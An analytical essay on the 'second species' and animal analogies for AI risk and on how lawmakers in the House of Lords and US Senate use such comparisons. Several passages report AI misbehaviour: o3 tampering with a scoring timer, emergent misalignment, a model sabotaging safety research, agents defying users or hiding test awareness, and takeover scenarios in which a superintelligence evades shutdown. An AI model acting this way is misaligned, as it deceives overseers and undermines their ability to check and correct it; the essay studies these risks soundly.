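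The word "intelligence" is also ambiguous. Flam (2025), in *AI Thinks It’s Smart. Chimps May Beg to Differ*, calls the concept "remarkably poorly understood", and Vinding complains that writers on AI shift between a narrow meaning, cognitive ability of the sort that tests measure, and a broad one, the ability to achieve goals in general. It is nearly true by definition that the more intelligent species has more power if intelligence is meant broadly. But in that sense, an AI that outperforms every mathematician has not yet surpassed humanity, whose ability to achieve its goals includes its power stations, armies and governments. AI may well surpass us in the narrow sense, but critics dispute whether power would follow. The comparison with animals therefore doesn't support a conclusion about AI's power if it uses the broad meaning for animals and the narrow one for AI.

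### Will AI have goals of its own?

Humans left Africa because they were clever and because, as Ngo observes, evolution had given them a relentless drive to survive and thrive. A calculator has no such drive, though it is better than anyone at sums. Of the four claims in his argument, Ngo is least sure of the one about AIs pursuing large-scale goals, and he admits that his reasoning may have been too anthropomorphic.

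The usual reason for expecting such goals is that almost any aim gives a system some reason to avoid shutdown and acquire resources, since both would help it succeed. Grace replies that this holds only for a system that consistently looks for the best way to achieve its aim, and real systems lie somewhere between a thermostat and that ideal. An AI might run a shop's advertising much as a competent manager would, without considering whether to seize the factory that makes the goods. A system also has less reason to acquire resources if its aim must be achieved soon, just as a chess player who cares only about winning her current timed game should not spend the next hour raising money for lessons.

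Even a system that considered seizing power might decide that the attempt wasn't worthwhile. Grace says she wants some good romance and that owning the universe would probably help, but that trying to take it over would be an absurd way to find love. Her point is that an agent has to weigh the usefulness of power against the difficulty of getting it. Getting it would presumably be easier for a superintelligence than for her, but nobody can say how much easier.

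In 2022 Grace also thought customers might mostly want tools that turn an input into an output, rather than systems that pursue objectives. That has not happened. Companies now sell agents, so customers don't have to plan each step. This makes the premise more plausible, but a goal that ends with the task is still very different from an animal's lifelong drive to survive.

Butler's version hardly needs this premise. His machines gain ground because people come to depend on them, and he writes in his letter that more people each day are already "bound down as slaves to tend them". A society could lose control in this way to systems that have no goals. But this is a different argument, and a legislator who accepted it would worry about how much of the economy runs on AI as well as how clever the best model is.

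### Apes did not design humans

The obvious objection to the gorilla problem is that people build AI, whereas gorillas had no say in what humans became. People choose the data and what to reward, and they can test a model before using it and discard it if they dislike the result. In the terms of the five questions, this difference may be a critical disanalogy, because human indifference to gorillas came from an evolutionary history that gorillas did not shape.

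Bostrom wrote in 2014 that humans have one advantage, since "we get to build the stuff". His own fable leaves this advantage out, because its sparrows look for an owl egg instead of designing an owl. The owl that hatches will eat small birds because owls always have. The fable therefore assumes the conflict that the argument is supposed to establish, whereas what AI will want is not settled in advance.

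Grace thinks training might bring an AI's values close enough to human values. She argues that people's values differ from one another, and that an AI whose values fell within the human range would be no worse, on average, than leaving the future to other people. She compares values to faces. A child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose, but image generators trained on many photographs almost never leave it out. A system that learns values from many examples might not leave out anything essential either.

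However, a system can know what people value without acting on it, and recent findings suggest that training fails to make systems act on what they know. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR described a case in which OpenAI's model o3 was asked to write a faster program. Instead, o3 found the answer that the scoring system had already computed, and interfered with the timer. METR then asked o3 ten times whether the user had intended this behaviour, and it answered no every time. Its training had evidently rewarded high scores more reliably than it had rewarded doing what people meant.

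Training a model on one narrow task can also change its behaviour elsewhere. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers about a fifth of the time to a set of unrelated questions, and sometimes declared that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples had asked for the same flawed code for a computer security class. So the model had learned something about the sort of character it was meant to be, which the researchers had not intended.

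Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) reported a similar effect in conditions closer to ordinary training. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways. When asked to help with code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented most of the other misbehavior, although the model still cheated.

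Evidence from 2026 comes from models in ordinary use rather than models that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July seemed mainly to be trying to reach the scoring of their own test, which nobody intended. METR's 44 incidents of agents defying their users are further examples. Developers can't simply test whether a model has the right goals, because a model such as Mythos Preview may recognise a test and not say so.

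These findings show that training does not reliably produce the goals developers intend, but not that it produces a lasting ambition to rule. Cheating on a test is very different from seeking control of the future, and current models do roughly what people ask most of the time. MacDiarmid's remedy also shows that developers can learn from such failures and correct some of them, which gorillas could not do with humans. The objection that people design AI therefore weakens the comparison, but would defeat it only if developers could choose a model's goals exactly.

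A model trained on human writing is also less alien than the word "species" suggests, which is somewhat reassuring because it has learned what kindness and promises are. But it has learned about fraud and conquest from the same writing, and its human manner may lead people to trust it too much. Carlsmith recalls Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska and believed he had a bond with them, until one killed and ate him and his girlfriend in 2003. Treadwell could at least see that he was dealing with bears, whereas developers train AI to seem human.

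### Would AI systems act as one group?

The word "species" also suggests that AI systems would act together. They may instead have different makers and aims, and people could use some of them to monitor the others. A system plotting against people would then have to evade other AI systems as well as humans.

But humans never acted as one group either. Gorillas lost their forests to farmers, loggers and miners who competed with each other and mostly had nothing against gorillas. AI systems could likewise gradually displace people while pursuing other things, without acting as one group. They would need to act together only to seize power deliberately. Even then, they may cooperate more easily than their separate ownership suggests, as the agents in OpenAI's test showed when they made contact with each other.

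Grace tests whether the argument proves too much by applying it to corporations. A large company pursues goals, can do far more than any individual, and doesn't share all of our values. By the same reasoning, companies should have taken control of the future from us. They do cause harm, but other people and institutions mostly contain it. A sound reply is that a company consists of people, who can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist. But this reply makes the danger depend on how far AI can manage without people, a factor missing from the comparison with animals.

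### What an extinction would require

Richards and colleagues build their case on that dependence. They argue that one species wipes out another by competing with it for resources, by hunting or overconsuming it, or by changing its environment. None of these applies to AI at present. People supply its electricity and chips, and it can't hunt anyone unless somebody gives it weapons. A superintelligence would presumably see that it needed us and try to keep us alive. It could do without us only once machines ran the mines, the shipping, the power plants and the chip factories. That would take a long time, and each step would be a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene.

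This is a strong argument against sudden extinction, because an AI that killed everyone today would soon lose its power supply. It is less relevant to control, since Butler's machines depended on people completely and still ruled them. The Devonian plants also give Richards and colleagues little support, because they destroyed other species without competing with them or intending anything.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the philosophers Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the argument from checkpoints formally. According to this argument, a dangerous superintelligence would have to pass several checkpoints, and people can prevent the disaster because they could intervene at each one. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues divide the checkpoints into those before and those after anyone has built a superintelligence, and they argue that the later ones offer little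 protection. A system that far exceeds people at planning, persuasion and hacking could earn money on the markets, break into military networks instead of waiting for access, and store copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to turn it off. Bostrom made a similar point in a 2015 talk, which AI Impacts quotes. He asked why the chimpanzees had not flicked the off switch on humanity, and answered that humans are an intelligent adversary that anticipates threats.

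This reply partly assumes what it needs to show. Swoboda and colleagues define a superintelligence as something that greatly exceeds humans in virtually every field, and then infer that it could overcome each obstacle. But the definition does not establish how much even the best persuasion or hacking can achieve when some people will not be persuaded and some networks have no outside connection.

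They are more convincing about the earlier checkpoint, the decision whether to build such a system. The psychologist Steven Pinker has advised anyone worried about a malevolent, all-powerful computer not to build one. To follow that advice, people would have to recognise a dangerous system before it was finished and have both the authority and the will to stop work on it. Rival developers would also have to agree to stop. None of this is assured. New abilities have often surprised the developers who trained the models. When the Future of Life Institute called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, no leading laboratory joined. Uuk works for that institute, but this fact is not disputed.

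The same paper examines two other common replies. One is that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI is already doing. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence of this, and note that in 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk. Even if the complaint were true, it would be a reason to talk less about the second species argument, not to think it mistaken. The other reply is that disasters require human folly, so we should concentrate on reducing folly. This advice is too general to be useful if "folly" means any mistake, and if it means particular errors, someone has to study the possible disasters to find out which errors matter.

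### What follows if the argument is sound

The argument can support conditional caution. If developers build systems more capable than people in most respects, and cannot give good grounds for believing that those systems have acceptable goals, they are taking a serious risk that may be hard to reverse. This reasoning assumes only that capability brings some power and that nobody can yet show the systems' goals to be acceptable, and the evidence for both is reasonably good. It does not require that intelligence alone made humans powerful, or that AI will resemble an animal.

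It cannot supply a probability. Suppose someone thinks each of Ngo's four claims 80% likely, given the ones before it. The chance that all four hold is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41, or 41%.

Someone who puts each at 50% gets about 6%. A reasonable person could hold either estimate, and the gorilla analogy does not help to choose between them. After listing her objections, Grace still calls existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but she sees no way to conclude that it is overwhelmingly likely.

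People also disagree about how much a small probability of catastrophe should influence us. Richards and colleagues liken the case for making extinction a global priority to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs every other consideration however unlikely it is. That is a fair criticism of anyone who argues this way, but Ngo warns against claiming that AI safety would remain a major priority even if the chance of catastrophe were much less than 1%. He prefers Russell's analogy, in which a message from space announces that aliens will land within a century. People might doubt the message, and doubt that the aliens were hostile, and still think it worth preparing. The analogy leaves out our option of not building advanced AI, because nobody on Earth decides whether the aliens come.

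The argument also gives no date for when machines might surpass humans. Butler thought in 1863 that the supremacy of machines was "simply a question of time", and Turing in 1951 allowed up to a thousand years. An estimate has to come from evidence about the progress of AI, not from the comparison with apes.

The second-species analogy does not determine which law to pass, and people who have used it favour different remedies. Butler's was to destroy the machines. Bostrom's fable of the sparrows suggests learning to control AI before building it. Russell proposes machines that are uncertain what people want and therefore have a reason to accept correction. Sam Altman, who went on to run OpenAI, argued in a passage quoted by AI Impacts that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, and concluded that the best outcome was probably for humans to merge with the machines.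 A legislator who cites the gorilla problem in support of a ban, a licence or a research budget also needs to establish whether the measure would work, what it would cost and whether other countries would go along with it.

Carlsmith uses the comparison when he has only two sentences to explain the risk. It works well for that purpose because it helps newcomers quickly see why greater intelligence might be dangerous even if nobody misuses it, which comparisons with aircraft and reactors do not. He also regrets how much it leaves out. Meeting a new kind of mind might call for curiosity and respect as well as fear, but the comparison to a rival species conveys only the fear.

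## Dogs, livestock and infants: what each comparison implies

People who expect AI to become more intelligent than humans disagree about what would happen to us, and the weaker creature a speaker compares us to often determines what the audience concludes. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak cheerfully compared us to dogs. In June 2015 he told a technology conference that he wanted humans to be "the family pet and be taken care of all the time", according to ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets*. He had started feeding his own dog steak, to treat it as he would want to be treated. Three months earlier, Elon Musk had used the same animal as a warning. In StarTalk's *The Future of Humanity with Elon Musk*, he said that we would be like a pet Labrador to a rapidly self-improving AI "if we're lucky".

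Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in a June 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post that anyone who wondered what life was like below the "apex intelligence" should "ask a chicken". Max Tegmark, speaking on Capitol Hill in April 2026, pointed to the cages at the Washington zoo and said that reckless development would leave humans worse off than the Neanderthals, according to Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, has written that a superintelligence may see humans as humans see ants. Hinton also has a hopeful comparison, in which AI is a mother and humans are her baby.

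These speakers all assume a large gap in intelligence. Their conclusions differ because people treat dogs, chickens and ants differently, and the size of the gap explains little of the difference in treatment. Pigs, for example, do well on many tests of animal intelligence, but people still eat them.

### Two claims about dogs

The dog comparison can mean that we could not understand what a superintelligence was doing. Steven Bartlett told Hinton in an interview that his French bulldog had no idea where Bartlett went in the morning, and Hinton replied that "the intelligence gap will be like that". *I Thought AI Extinction Risk Was Sci-Fi. Then I Read the Research*, Mike's essay for sceptical newcomers, also compares the gap to the one between humans and dogs, and concludes that we could no longer understand the AI, edit it or shut it down.

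Pablo has no language in which to ask what Bartlett does, so he can't find out. People can question an AI system, read records of what it did, and use other systems to check it. Checking is often easier than discovering. Nobody can quickly find the two huge primes whose product is a given 600-digit number, but any computer can instantly confirm them once someone has. Many plans are harder to check than a multiplication, though, and a system might give false explanations. We would probably understand some of what a superintelligence did, which is more than Pablo manages but may not be enough.

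A dog learns that the lead means a walk, but from the back seat of a car it can't tell a trip to the vet for a vaccination from a trip to be put down. It needs to know which trip to resist, which is much less than understanding veterinary medicine. People overseeing an AI would face a similar task. They could do without most of the details if they could reliably recognise the plans they ought to stop.

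The other claim is that we would live at a superintelligence's discretion. This could be true even if we understood it well. In England an owner may ask a vet to kill a healthy dog, while German law requires a reasonable cause for killing one. Dogs are safer under the German law, but people wrote both laws and can change them, and dogs have no say in either.

Musk and Wozniak made this second claim. Wozniak thought robots would use their discretion kindly because they would realise that they needed us and, as Snyder (2015) reports, that they had to preserve nature, which includes humans. He also expected them to feel some gratitude towards us as the "gods originally". These are guesses about what robots will want, and the history of dogs doesn't support them. People kept dogs because dogs were useful or lovable. Plenty of people who understood the value of nature have also destroyed it.

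### Numbers, welfare and freedom

Whether dogs are doing well depends on what we measure. Common estimates put the world's dogs at between 700 million and a billion, and its grey wolves at 200,000 to 250,000. Taking 800 million dogs and 250,000 wolves gives

800,000,000 ÷ 250,000 = 3,200 dogs for every wolf.

By this measure, the wolves whose descendants became dogs did far better than the other wolves. But most of the world's dogs roam streets and villages, and many of them die young.

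Chickens have been even more successful in numbers. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, about ten for each person alive, and the great majority are chickens. A chicken bred for meat typically lives about six weeks, in a shed with thousands of others. A superintelligence could keep far more humans alive than today and still treat them horribly.

Even a Labrador's position is riskier than it sounds. The ASPCA, an American animal charity, estimates that shelters in the United States killed about 334,000 dogs in 2024. The country has roughly 90 million pet dogs, so this is about 0.37% of that number, or one for every 270. Among the world's 8.2 billion people, the same rate would mean

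8,200,000,000 × 0.0037 ≈ 30 million killings a year,

which is about half the number who now die of all causes. Some of the dogs were very ill or dangerous, so the figure overstates how often people kill healthy ones. It is also much lower than it was in the 1970s, when American shelters killed many millions of dogs and cats a year. Owners brought the number down by sterilising more of their pets and adopting more strays. The dogs had no say in it, and few people would want a superintelligence to protect them by sterilising them.

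Wolves are scarce and often hungry, but they decide where to go and when to breed. Zoo animals are fed but don't make these choices. Tidière and colleagues compared 59 mammal species in 2016 and found that more than 80% of them lived longer in zoos than in the wild. Tegmark's zoo therefore illustrates lost freedom well but early death poorly. Musk gave a more extreme example in the StarTalk interview. An AI told to maximise human happiness might capture everyone and inject their brains with dopamine and serotonin because it had decided that these chemicals cause happiness.

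Someone who says "we would be like dogs" may mean that we will be fed, which is comforting, or that someone else will decide whether we have children, which is alarming. A legislator who hears the comparison should ask which the speaker means.

### People are the breeders

At present, humans are in the position of the dog breeder, not the dog. Dogs descend from wolves that were living alongside people at least 14,000 years ago, and for much of the time since, people have favoured the animals whose behaviour suited them. AI developers do something similar when they reward the behaviour they want and discard models that disappoint them.

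An experiment with foxes shows how much breeders can change an animal's temperament. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes from fur farms for tameness alone. In a typical generation his team let about a fifth of the females and a twentieth of the males breed. By the sixth generation some pups whimpered for attention and licked the researchers. Such pups made up 18% of the tenth generation and 35% of the twentieth. Belyaev's team didn't need to know which genes were responsible, just as AI developers can train a model without knowing what most of the numbers inside it do.

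The fox-breeding result is encouraging, but the pups didn't know that researchers were selecting for tameness, so they couldn't fake it. Some AI models can recognise a test, so developers who try to select for good behaviour may instead select for good behaviour under observation.

Breeding for good behaviour also doesn't guarantee control of an animal stronger than the breeder. Farmers have kept cattle for about 10,000 years and have had good reason to prefer docile ones. Yet American health officials found that cattle killed 21 people in four farming states between 2003 and 2008. Single bulls caused ten of those deaths, and in 16 cases the animal appeared to have struck on purpose. Most farmers handle bulls safely, but they rely on fences, nose rings and castration as well as breeding. They can do so because they are cleverer than the bull. People would have to depend much more on a superintelligence's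 temperament, because they could no longer count on outwitting it.

Hinton makes a related point with a tiger cub. He says the cub is cuddly, but its owner had better be sure that it will never want to kill anyone when it grows up. He concedes that a tiger is born with the instincts that make it dangerous, whereas we don't know whether we can make AI systems that never want to hurt us. The comparison is a good argument for finding out early whether we can. As a prediction, it has the same fault as Bostrom's owl, because everyone already knows that tigers grow up to be dangerous.

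Dogs also cannot negotiate with their owners, pass laws about them or inspect their homes. People can still do all of this with AI companies, and can refuse to let them build a superintelligence. The dog comparison therefore doesn't describe our position now, but it may describe where we could end up if we gave up those powers. *Elon Musk claims artificial intelligence will treat humans like ‘labradors’* (Siegel, 2015) reports that Musk's interviewer, Neil deGrasse Tyson, extended the comparison by adding that computers could choose to breed docile humans and eradicate the violent ones.

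Measuring the gap in dogs is also a problem because animal abilities can't be ranked on a single scale. Mike's essay includes a well-known picture by the blogger Tim Urban that ranks them this way, as a staircase with chickens below us and superintelligence far above. Yet dogs follow a pointing finger to hidden food better than chimpanzees do, while chimpanzees are much better with tools. Mounk, a political scientist, suggested to Hinton that much of human intelligence rests on complex skills we share with cats and dogs, such as placing our feet safely and noticing a predator. "As far above us as we are above dogs" therefore has no exact meaning. An AI could still threaten us without beating us at everything, if it were much better at whatever brings power.

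### Horses, ants and Neanderthals

According to InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом, який витіснить людей із ролі головних* (2026), Tegmark said in an October 2026 interview that people keep horses because they find them useful or simply like them, but destroy ants that get in the way. He imagined robots that wanted to cover California with data centres. If they tried to demolish people's houses and the owners resisted, the robots might treat them as an obstacle and call what followed self-defence.

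Usefulness protected horses only until machines could do their work more cheaply. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and lorries had replaced most of them. This happened without anyone turning against horses, and many of those that remain live well because people enjoy them. If AI took over most human work, Wozniak's argument that robots would need us would likewise no longer hold. Unlike horses, however, people own property and vote, so they could claim a share of what the machines produced as long as the law was still enforced.

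The comparison with ants illustrates indifference. The writer Sam Harris, whom Mike quotes, observed that we don't hate ants and sometimes step around them, but we kill them without a qualm when we put up a building. The comparison is useful against the view that AI would have to be malicious to be dangerous. It is less useful as a forecast of extinction, because ants are thriving. By one estimate there are 20 quadrillion of them, or about 2.5 million per person. They survive because they are tiny and can live almost anywhere. Humans need farmland, water and power stations, so in a contest over land we would be more like the large animals that lost their habitats. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who spoke alongside Tegmark in April, made that comparison when he pointed to the species that humans have driven extinct.

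Zeng drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same facts. He called AI a mirror of human society and argued that people who learned to treat other animals with more empathy could teach AI to be altruistic towards us. The idea has some basis, since models learn from human writing, but nobody has shown that treating farm animals better would make a superintelligence kinder.

Neanderthals are the only other human species on the list. *We Are the Neanderthals* (Pinheiro, 2026) dates their meeting with our ancestors in Eurasia to about 45,000 years ago, and notes that they controlled fire, made sophisticated tools and cared for injured companions. They had disappeared by about 40,000 years ago. This is weak evidence that the more intelligent species wins, because their brains were as large as ours and researchers still disagree about how much of the decline came from competition and how much from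 changes in climate, small populations or interbreeding.

They are better evidence that a people can disappear without a war. Suppose a population of 10,000 shrinks by 5% in each generation of 25 years. After 90 generations, or 2,250 years, there are

10,000 × 0.95⁹⁰ ≈ 99 people left.

Over three generations the loss is only 14%, so nobody would have seen a catastrophe in their lifetime. A gradual loss of influence to AI could be just as hard to notice, though it would presumably happen much faster. But unlike humans with AI, neither the Neanderthals nor the gorillas created their rivals.

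### The mother and the baby

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton said that trying to keep AI "submissive" would fail because systems much smarter than us would find ways around our controls (Egan, *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive superintelligent*). He expects any intelligent agent to develop the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control, according to Fortune (2025). He proposes instead that we build AI that cares for us as a mother cares for her baby. He calls that relationship the only model we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. He repeated the idea in New York in 2026, and cognitive scientists disputed it, according to TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026). In October, a Spanish news agency was still pairing it with the tiger cub comparison (ABC Color, *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*,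 2026).

The mother and baby is not Hinton's only model. In the June interview he described a dim chief executive, probably the son of the last one, whose clever assistant makes all his ideas work. He keeps his position until the assistant asks why the company needs him. "Control" is also too strong a word for what a baby has; the comparison is about being cared for. A baby can get its mother to feed it by crying, but it can't choose the food or where the family lives.

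To explain why mothers care for their babies, Hinton mentions hormones and says that a mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying. zhangxinyue (2025) reports that he also mentioned social pressure. Experiments on rats support the role of hormones. A female rat that has never had pups usually avoids newborns or attacks them, and starts looking after them only after several days in their company. In 1972 Joseph Terkel and Jay Rosenblatt pumped blood from rats that had just given birth into rats that had never been pregnant. The recipients began caring for pups within about 15 hours. Something in the blood had activated behaviour that their brains were already prepared for.

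Evolution prepared them because care spreads the genes that produce it. In the biologist William Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping a relative spreads if

r × b > c,

where b is the benefit to the relative, c is the cost to the helper, and r is how closely the two are related. For a mother and her child r is ½, so care pays when the child gains more than twice what the mother loses. Nothing like this connects an AI system to its users. It has no hormones and no inherited brain circuits for parenting, and it passes on no genes by keeping us alive.

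Developers would have to produce the caring by other means, and Hinton says it isn't clear to him how. They can already reward a model for behaving in a caring way, but rewards don't reliably produce the motive that developers intend, as the cheating by OpenAI's o3 showed.

Hinton thinks that if someone did succeed, the caring would last. Fanatical Futurist (2025) quotes him as saying that most superintelligent mothers would not want to remove their maternal instinct, "because they don't want us to die". This is reasonable, since anyone who cares about a child has a reason not to take a pill that would end the caring. But by the same reasoning, an AI with a slightly wrong goal would protect that goal from correction. Hinton's claim also covers only most of the mothers, and they would have to be able to restrain any that did remove the instinct.

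Human mothers are not a perfect guarantee of care either. When Bartlett said "Not all mothers", Hinton agreed and added that bad things happen in those cases. Between 1756 and 1760, when London's Foundling Hospital had to accept every infant brought to it, it took in almost 15,000, many from parents too poor to feed them. In *Mommy Issues*, Dupré asks whether a maternal instinct exists at all. The evidence suggests that something like one exists but is neither automatic nor confined to mothers, because fathers and adoptive parents also become devoted to children by looking after them. This slightly helps Hinton's case because it means care doesn't require pregnancy, though it still requires a brain that is ready to learn it.

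Fei-Fei Li, a leading computer vision researcher, told the same conference that Hinton had chosen "the wrong way to frame it", and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her objection would apply even if his plan worked. Babies accept total dependence because they have no choice, and good mothers raise them to become independent, but Hinton's plan has no stage at which humans would become independent of AI.

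The comparison implies a research programme, but not what legislators should require in the meantime. Hinton uses other comparisons for that. In October 2026 he called for developers to prove that frontier AI was safe before release, as drug companies must with drugs (虎嗅网 (2026), in *Hinton最新访谈*). The same month he said that we are creating "alien beings" and joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). Someone could support either measure without accepting the comparison of AI to a mother.

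The table gives the most natural reading of each comparison. The last column shows a policy that would fit it, though no comparison is enough to justify a policy.

| Humans as | Intent of the stronger party | What we would understand | Our welfare | A policy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet dogs | Affection, on the owner's terms | Routines, but few reasons | Often good, with little freedom | Keep the legal and practical power to say no |
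| Chickens | Use | Almost nothing | Bad, however many of us there are | Don't hand over control |
| Horses | Use, sometimes affection | Some commands | Good while we are useful or liked | Secure people's income and rights before AI replaces their work |
| Ants | Indifference | Nothing | Fine until we are in the way | Limit the land, energy and machinery that AI can command |
| Neanderthals | Competition, perhaps without hostility | A good deal | Slow decline | Don't create the rival, and watch for gradual loss of influence |
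| Owners of a tiger cub | Unknown until it grows up | Its present behaviour, but not its future | Good at first, then possibly fatal | Require evidence about its temperament before making it stronger |
| Babies | Care | Almost nothing | Usually good, with total dependence | Fund research on building care into AI, and restrict release until it works |

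## How lawmakers use these comparisons and respond to them

Legislators mostly compare AI with things that governments have already tried to control. Comparisons with animals are rare in legislatures. Nobody likened people to dogs in the House of Lords' two debates on advanced AI in January 2026, or at a US Senate hearing on AI in July 2023. The physicist Max Tegmark used his comparisons with zoo cages and Neanderthals on Capitol Hill in April 2026, but he is not a lawmaker.

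### Two debates in the House of Lords

Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened the debate of 8 January by asking how the government would keep advanced AI safe and controllable. He briefly made the second species argument, saying that AI companies were creating the first entity more intelligent than humans and that it would not let us unplug it, as in the film *Ex Machina*. According to Hansard (2026), he wanted Britain to recognise the threat of extinction, prevent the development of superintelligence within its borders and promote an international ban.

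Lord Goldsmith, also a Conservative, asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power plants do. This was the most specific comparison in either debate, because a law could require such a device. But he only raised it as a question, and he based his support for a ban on the warnings of AI experts. Baroness Browning recalled that Parliament had learned about the harms of the internet far too late. Baroness Harding proposed an inquiry like Mary Warnock's into embryo research, in which philosophers and social scientists would consider what AI ought to do. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, likened the world's response to Alan Turing's 1951 warning to telling an alien civilisation that we were out of the office. He credited the joke to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had told it to the US Senate in 2023.

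Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, from the governing Labour Party, opened the second debate on 29 January by asking about an international moratorium on developing superintelligence. He anticipated the objection that the world is too hostile for a treaty, pointing out that rival countries had agreed to reduce nuclear weapons in the 1980s and to ban chemical weapons in the 1990s (Hansard, 2026). He also cited Warnock as proof that Britain could set a standard for others.

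Lord Strasburger said experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 5% to 20%, and that even 1% would be unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry. Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, cited the treaty on chemical weapons as a model and social media as a warning. Clement-Jones cited the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservatives, used nuclear weapons to argue against a one-sided moratorium. He said North Korea has them even though they are hard to build and easy to observe. He thought superintelligence would be easier to build and hide, so such a moratorium would only constrain the West.

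The table sorts the main comparisons by the policy each speaker was arguing for.

| Comparison | For a ban or moratorium | For another measure | Against a moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons treaties and their limits | Hunt, Foster | | Markham |
| Warnock's inquiry | Hunt | Harding, Tarassenko, Clement-Jones | |
| Safety in aviation or nuclear power | Strasburger | Goldsmith | |
| Montreal Protocol | Clement-Jones | | |
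| The internet or social media | Foster | Browning | |
| Another thinking being | Fairfax | Clement-Jones | Patel |

Of these fifteen uses, seven supported a ban or moratorium, six supported something else and two accompanied opposition to a moratorium. But of the ten peers who spoke on 29 January, excluding the minister, five favoured a moratorium and five doubted that it was possible or wise. Supporters used more comparisons. Four of the five cited a treaty or another industry, while the fifth, the Bishop of Hereford, argued that machines lack wisdom and love. Among the doubters, only Markham based his objection on a comparison. The others thought that President Trump would block an agreement, that nobody could enforce one, or that discovery should not be suppressed.

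Supporters of a moratorium may need comparisons more than doubters do, because they are asking for something new and have to show that it is possible, while doubters need only point to the difficulties.

Lawmakers also used the same comparison to support different policies. Hunt used Warnock to argue for a moratorium, while Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium unenforceable and supported Harding's proposal for a commission. Lord Patel made his own version of the second species argument, saying that humans, "the only species that can think", had got where they are through lying and deviousness and were now building machines that could do the same. Fairfax had wanted a ban on similar grounds, but Patel concluded that moratoriums would not work and called for measured regulation and cooperation with other countries.

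Several speakers got their facts wrong. Hunt said that over 98% of the world's nations had ratified the agreements he cited. That is true of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the nuclear treaty he seems to have meant, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, was between the United States and the Soviet Union, and it collapsed in 2019. Strasburger said that most AI researchers in a 2022 survey gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, but the figure was 48%. Hunt repeated a mistaken claim Harding had made three weeks earlier, that embryos could survive for only a couple of days in Warnock's time. Clement-Jones was wrong about how quickly countries joined the Montreal Protocol, and nobody in the chamber corrected him.

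The format encourages such mistakes. Speakers on 29 January had about four minutes each, and a government whip interrupted to remind them of the limit. A peer can cite a treaty in that time, but checking whether it fits AI takes much longer.

Neither minister discussed whether any of the precedents fitted. On 8 January Lord Leong said that AI was a general-purpose technology with uses in every sector, and that the government therefore believed most of it should be regulated at the point of use. Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether this gave the developers of general AI a free pass. Leong replied that AI has several levels, including infrastructure, data and models, and that the government had to be careful about which one to regulate. Baroness Lloyd defended the same approach on 29 January. The government rejected or postponed what the speakers wanted without disputing the history they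 cited. Calling AI a general-purpose technology supported the government's position much as a precedent supported the other side's, because it made existing regulators look like the natural choice.

### The printing press, the atom bomb and the nuclear plant

The Senate had used some of the same comparisons almost three years earlier. On 16 May 2023, in the hearing printed as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the Republican senator Josh Hawley asked whether AI would be like the printing press, which spread knowledge and liberty, or like the atom bomb, whose consequences still haunt us. He said nobody knew, because the answer depended partly on what Americans did next. The question was a good way to open a hearing, but it gave legislators nothing specific to put in a bill. Sam Altman of OpenAI chose the hopeful comparison, saying that AI could be "a printing press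 moment". He then proposed that the government license and test models above some threshold of capability.

Senator Lindsey Graham offered nuclear power as a precedent for licensing AI. He said people can't simply build a nuclear power plant, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to license it. He asked the three witnesses whether AI tools should need a licence too, and whether a new agency should oversee them. Altman agreed to both. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, agreed to the agency. Christina Montgomery of IBM thought some tools might need a licence but opposed a new agency, and Graham told her he couldn't understand why.

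The exchange shows how quickly a nuclear comparison can win agreement. Within a few minutes Graham had two witnesses in favour of an agency, and soon afterwards Altman agreed that it should be able to take a licence away. Graham had not asked what an applicant would have to prove, which is the hardest part of licensing AI. Before Altman agreed, Graham had also mentioned ladders, whose makers must meet standards and can be sued if a ladder fails. Ladders need no licence, so this example supported a different rule from the nuclear one.

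Senator Richard Durbin was more careful with these comparisons. Marcus had suggested an international body modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, but Durbin set aside both CERN and the nuclear examples because government had been involved in those fields from the start. In terms of the five questions, early government involvement was a feature of the source that AI lacked. Durbin asked how an American agency could control AI that arrived from abroad. Altman cited another nuclear precedent, the International Atomic Energy Agency, and also pointed to US influence over the companies and the supply of chips.

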